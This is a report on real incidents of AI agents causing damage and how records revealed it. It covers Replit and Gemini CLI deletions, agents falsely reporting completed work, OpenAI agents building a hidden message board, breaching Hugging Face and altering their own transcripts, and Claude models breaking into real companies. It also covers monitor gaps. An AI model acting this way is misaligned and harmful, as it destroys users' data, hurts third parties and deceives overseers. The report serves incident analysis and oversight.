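The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit could not roll databases back. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

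Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he said users could restore a backup with one click and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones.

The rollback covers the conversation with the agent as well as the database, according to a description that The Stack quotes. A user who restores the database without first saving the transcript could therefore lose the record of the accident.

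SaaStr also claims that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Lemkin says that the agent also covered up bugs with fake data and reports, misrepresented a test, and created a database of 4,000 records about fictional people. These claims come from Lemkin's side alone. If they are accurate, a program that only counted records would have found a well-filled database, while a state diff would have shown thousands of unrequested new records.

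Whether the transcript showed the deletion depends on which commands the agent ran. `DROP TABLE` is explicit, but the name of a migration script may not be. The transcript showed that the commands affected live data only if it also contained the app's database settings. The report about the chance of recovery was false, and a judge who trusted it would have counted recoverable data as permanently lost.

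### Gemini CLI

Also in July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He described the loss, under the user name anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*.

Gupta wanted to move the files from his coding experiments to a new folder, according to Slashdot. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* and a longer report reproduced there describe the sequence of calls. Gupta first asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. It called `mkdir`, the command for creating a folder, and then moved the files as if the folder existed.

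Gupta found out when he looked for the new folder and it wasn't there. After several failed searches, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. It told him the files were in an unknown location outside the folder it had permission to search.

Gupta instead concluded that each move had overwritten the previously moved file, leaving only the last one. Attempts to undo the moves reportedly failed.

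An invented example with `mv`, the Unix command for moving files, shows how this could happen. Each command in the table prints nothing if it succeeds.

| Command | If the folder `project` exists | If nothing called `project` exists at the start |
|---|---|---|
| `mv notes.txt ../project` | The notes move into the folder | The notes become a file called `project` |
| `mv plan.txt ../project` | The plan moves into the folder | The plan replaces the notes |
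| `mv budget.txt ../project` | The budget moves into the folder | The budget replaces the plan |

The transcript of these three commands is the same whether all three files end up in the folder or two of them are lost. Listing the folder after `mkdir` would have revealed the problem before the first move.

`mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, so a silent failure would be unusual. The harness may not have passed the error to the agent, or the agent may have overlooked it. The public account is based on what Gupta and the agent worked out afterwards, so the failed folder creation is plausible but not established.

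If the transcript contained an error from `mkdir`, a reader could infer the losses by working out what the later moves would do. Otherwise, the transcript contained no evidence of them. If Gupta's reconstruction is right, the agent also misreported the losses by describing overwritten files as misplaced. A user who believed that would have searched other folders for files that no longer existed.

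### Agents with mail and shell access

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, covers a wider range of changes. Six agents ran on separate virtual machines and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the shell. Over two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. This is not ordinary use, but several cases include direct evidence of what changed, because the owners could inspect the machines and mailboxes.

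#### Completion reports that the environment contradicted

A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local mail setup instead. It then reported that the reset was complete and that it had deleted the secret. When its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the email was still there. The reset had only cut Ash off from its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The transcript included the reset, but also Ash's false claim that the email was deleted.

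In another case, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and replied "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and hard-to-stop processes as problems, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. "Setup Complete!" was not false in the same way as the claim about the email, because the monitoring did exist. But Ash did not mention that a short request had put two permanent processes on the owner's server. A reader who saw the scripts' code could infer this.

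A claim can also be true of one part of the environment and false of another. After a complaint about privacy, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. The names were still in its current session, which contained the whole conversation. Another researcher discovered this because Ash had acknowledged in a separate chat that it knew one of the people. Checking only the memory files would have confirmed the deletion.

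#### Costs and storage

Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, had instructions to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens. The arrangement had no end point, and Flux added a scheduled job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

In a storage test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her and sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The agents' memory files kept growing, and the mail server eventually stopped working. Neither agent told its owner about the growing storage. The owner knew because the researcher had asked him to measure it. The transcripts could include every email and memory update without showing how close the server was to its limit.

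#### Permissions

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the agent Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already dealt with this person, it detected the wrong user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, then deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and reassigned administrator access.

If the transcript shows display names but not user IDs, a judge can't tell these actions from ones the owner requested. Adding the IDs would let a careful judge spot the impostor.

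Ash also stored a link to an online document of rules that it had written with a researcher, who could edit the document at any time. The researcher later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the Discord server. A state diff of Ash's machine would have listed the new link on the first day but not the researcher's later edit, even though that edit changed how Ash behaved.

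#### Messages

A researcher, again using the false identity, told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed accusations against a named person to its full mailing list. Within minutes, recipients were asking the researcher about the email. The transcript could contain the whole email but not its effects on the recipients, and deleting the sent copy would not reverse those effects.

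The agents resisted some attempts. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to edit stored emails directly. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they occur, so the number of cases in the paper is not an error rate.

### The cases together

| Case | Main damage | What the transcript could show | How people found out | Recovery |
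|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Loss of the live database and access to its backups | Deletion stated, loss of backups implied, live data absent | Crane does not say | Complete, according to Railway |
| Replit, July 2025 | Loss of the live database | Deletion stated or implied, shared live database absent, rollback misreported | Lemkin returned to the project | The rollback worked |
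| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Loss of all files but one, as Gupta reconstructed it | Loss implied or absent, then misreported | Gupta looked for the folder | Attempts reportedly failed |
| Ash and the secret email | Loss of the agent's mail setup | Reset stated, deletion of the email misreported | The owner opened the mailbox | The owner reinstalled the mail software |
| Ash and the monitoring request | Two endless background scripts | Permanent processes implied | The researcher was testing for it | Not reported |
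| Ash and the false owner | Loss of memory files, and a new administrator | Actions stated, impostor absent or implied | The researcher was testing for it | Not reported |
| Ash and the warning email | False accusations sent to many people | Text stated, effects on recipients absent | Recipients asked about it | Not possible for mail already read |

All three accidents outside the laboratory are deletions. This may be more because deletions are easy to notice than because agents cause them especially often. A missing database can stop a business within minutes, but an account given too many permissions works as before, and a customer who gets the same letter twice may never complain.

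The table includes only damage that somebody noticed and chose to publish. If an agent replaced a supplier's bank account number and nobody checked it, nobody would have reported it. The table therefore likely underrepresents the changes that are hardest to find in a transcript, and it can't show how often transcripts omit damage. There is also no count of harmless runs with the same agents, so the cases can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

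The people telling these stories have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his post, and Abdelwahab's reply promotes Railway's other tools for agents. Crane also retells secondhand reports of earlier accidents with Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands. Shapira and colleagues have put the full Discord conversations from their study online, so readers can compare the agents' messages with the researchers' account.

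## Mishaps in AI companies' own training and test runs

AI companies run their agents on their own machines and can keep every call, tool return and line of reasoning, along with server and network logs, which is far more than Crane and Lemkin had. When an agent does damage during a company's own training or testing, investigators can therefore often tell whether the effect went unrecorded or was recorded but not noticed in time because nobody read the records.

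### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's agent model ROME reportedly opened network connections that no task required and used the training machines to mine cryptocurrency. The developers reportedly learned of this from firewall alerts, not from the rewards or transcripts.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, describes a training system made up of three programs. One runs the training, another runs the sandboxes (the closed-off computers where the agent acts), and a third manages what passes between the model and the sandboxes. Any such system has to keep the model's output to train on it, so if the agent started the mining with a tool call, that call should have been in the training record. The traffic that followed would not have been recorded there unless the mining program printed something.

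In ROME's case, the record most likely contained the agent's mining command, but only the firewall detected its effect. This is an inference from how such training works, and it assumes that the agent wrote the command openly instead of running a script that contained it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities.

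#### How isolated agents exchanged messages

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes all used the same login to fetch software packages from one internal server, which did not keep its users' activity apart. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

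OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave notes on it, using folder names. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the days that followed. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

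A state diff of any single sandbox would have missed these messages because they were on the shared server. A diff of the server would have listed thousands of new folders unrelated to software packages. The test's designers had isolated the agents, but that isolation did not cover the server.

Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work longer.

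#### Warnings that people did read

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this activity weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

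Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered. People read several of the warnings but treated each as a separate technical problem, so "recorded but unread" does not quite describe this case.

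#### Two companies with half the evidence each

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. By then it knew an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

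Hugging Face thus had records of the damage, but they did not identify the attacker. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the break-in. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, after agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's access roles. The next day, responders following up on the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server.

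OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role nine days after the intrusion began, by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. This was partly luck, because OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert had not contributed to the attack. Without the alert, the server's address in Hugging Face's records might still have led investigators to OpenAI, but probably later.

#### What the investigators' logs could not settle

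Two METR employees and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. This is far more than outside investigators usually get. The three could use these records to trace how agents found the board, divided up work and decided to join the attack.

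A small fraction of the messages and activity was still missing from the data, partly because agents also used other boards. The times of many events are reconstructed. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July. The material was also too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit, the investigators mistook an agent's name, which appeared all over the board, for the name of a project phase.

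The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored them worked. The agents' reasoning contains evidence for both views. A reader couldn't tell which is right from a log of actions alone, because the first steps would look much the same with either motive.

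Some of OpenAI's reassurances also depend on how complete its logs are. One agent replaced a trusted software image on the package server with its own version, which other test runs could have picked up. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did. This finding is less reassuring if the logs did not record every download and every program start.

#### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents soon worked out answers that would pass the test without solving the tasks. Many did not simply submit them, because they expected a judge to read their transcripts and check how they had found the answers. According to METR, OpenAI had no such check. But because agents expected one, they put a great deal of effort into ways to edit, delete or falsify their own records.

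Some attempts succeeded. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had at some point run a different command from the one it appeared to run, although always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the log preserved each call exactly as the agent wrote it, but the call no longer described what ran.

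This resembles the concealment that Lang and colleagues predict, except that here the evaluator did not exist. OpenAI describes the agents' reasoning as highly explicit about these attempts, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught attempts that a monitor reading only the calls might miss.

#### Training had already rewarded similar behaviour

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of earlier runs. It found that training had rewarded agents for changes that nobody wanted. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test copy of a social media site. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward.

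The reward evidently depended on the time on the post but not on how it got there. A check of the post alone would have passed, but a state diff of the whole machine would have included the new access rights. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and was also rewarded.

Agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often over part of one training run. This fits the earlier account of how training can reinforce harmful methods, but a rise within a single run doesn't prove that the reward caused it, because the tasks and the model's abilities may also have changed. The records contained the behaviour throughout, but the model kept learning from it until someone checked them.

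Anthropic caught an earlier problem more quickly. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded only three days of training and resumed from a copy of the model that had not yet learned the habit. This problem was easier to spot because the notes were in the text that the model produced.

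### Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says the company informed the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

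All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

#### Effects outside the test environment

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported, in a longer assessment, that the model deleted a user's account in one of these runs. The account was in the real company's database, so inspecting the test environment would not have revealed the deletion. The transcript contained the deletion call, but only the company could know what the account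 had held and whether anyone could restore it.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get into the company's database.

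A published package can affect people unknown to both the agent and the evaluator. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that were deliberately testing new packages, which would have limited the damage. But the evaluator had no control over whose systems were affected, and PyPI's security system, not Anthropic or Irregular, removed the package.

The third incident involved an internal research model whose assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into the systems of an unrelated company. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

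#### What the old transcripts recovered

The transcripts were enough to find all three incidents months later. They recorded the models' calls, the responses from outside systems and the reasoning in between. They also contained signs that outside machines were installing the package. Mythos 5 commented on these signs but took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

The transcripts did not state that the internet connection was real, and their instructions stated the opposite. A judge who trusted the instructions would have mistaken an attack on a real company for ordinary progress on a test.

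The tool returns were better evidence of whether the systems were real than the model's reasoning was. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the returns from the run one at a time, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the returns probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

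Anthropic at first relied on the models' written reasoning. In its July post, it said that the models believed they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The later assessment withdraws this claim as too strong to base on what a model wrote about itself. It finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete it. The practical lesson for anyone who judges transcripts is to read the tool returns separately from the agent's comments on them.

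#### The incident that the first search missed

The July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, and scanning them revealed a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in the harness prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then broke into an outside party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

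Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Checking whether the method finds the known incidents is a sensible test, though four incidents is a small sample. The first pass can also find only signs that appear in the text. If an agent ran a script that contacted an outside server and printed nothing, the transcript might not contain the server's address.

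A network log could reveal such a connection. Anthropic's July post says that the company and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that some network logs existed. In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs for these tests and who was responsible for reading them. He had asked this before, and writes that Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not answer it. The letter gives only Casar's side of the exchange, but his question is a good one. Either nobody read the logs in time, or there were no logs and a connection missing from the transcripts may now be impossible to find.

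### The Medicare portal

An AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Its developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government did on 10 September.

The access went undiscovered for between 44 and 74 days. The records may have lacked it, or they may have contained it and nobody had read them; the dates don't show which. Another 10 to 40 days passed between the discovery and the report to the government. Missing records can't fully explain this second delay, because the developer already knew that something had happened, although it may have needed time to establish the details. By comparison, Anthropic took three days to start informing the organisations in its first three cases, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

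The total of 84 days matters most to a portal's owner, because access logs may expire in that time and anyone whose data the agent read has had no reason to take precautions.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been reading only part of what they recorded. OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of the coding agents that its own staff use, not of agents in research runs such as ExploitGym. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

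OpenAI has extended its monitoring of reasoning and tool actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and page them at any hour in the most serious cases. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let the run continue even though they understood that agents were misusing the server. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the machines that run the agents, and a common standard for monitoring accounts and networks across its research systems.

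Anthropic has built a classifier, a model that labels tool calls as permitted or suspicious before they run. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each run, and to give the monitor a description of what the exercise allows. That description would let the monitor identify a real company as off limits, even if the agent had concluded otherwise.

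The companies' evidence that these measures work comes from replaying incidents they already understood. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The same kind of monitor could work on OpenAI's incident, because the agents there had been open about their deception.

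More alerts also mean more decisions for human reviewers, who had already made mistakes. In Anthropic's training, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A model could also learn during training to avoid whatever the monitor detects. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training runs to avoid encouraging this.

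### When the developers found out

| Case | Date of the act | Developer learned of it | What revealed it | Missing or unread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's network connections and mining | By December 2025 | By December 2025 | Firewall alerts, reportedly | Commands probably recorded, traffic probably missing from the transcripts |
| First message board on OpenAI's server | From 12 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | An internal team noticed it | Recorded and read, but leaders did not learn of it or see its importance |
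| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | An alert about other activity, then credentials that matched Hugging Face's records | Mostly recorded, but nobody connected the records in time |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Calls recorded but unread, full effects on outside systems missing |
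| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | A scan of transcripts that the first search had missed | Recorded but unread |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | Not known | Not known |
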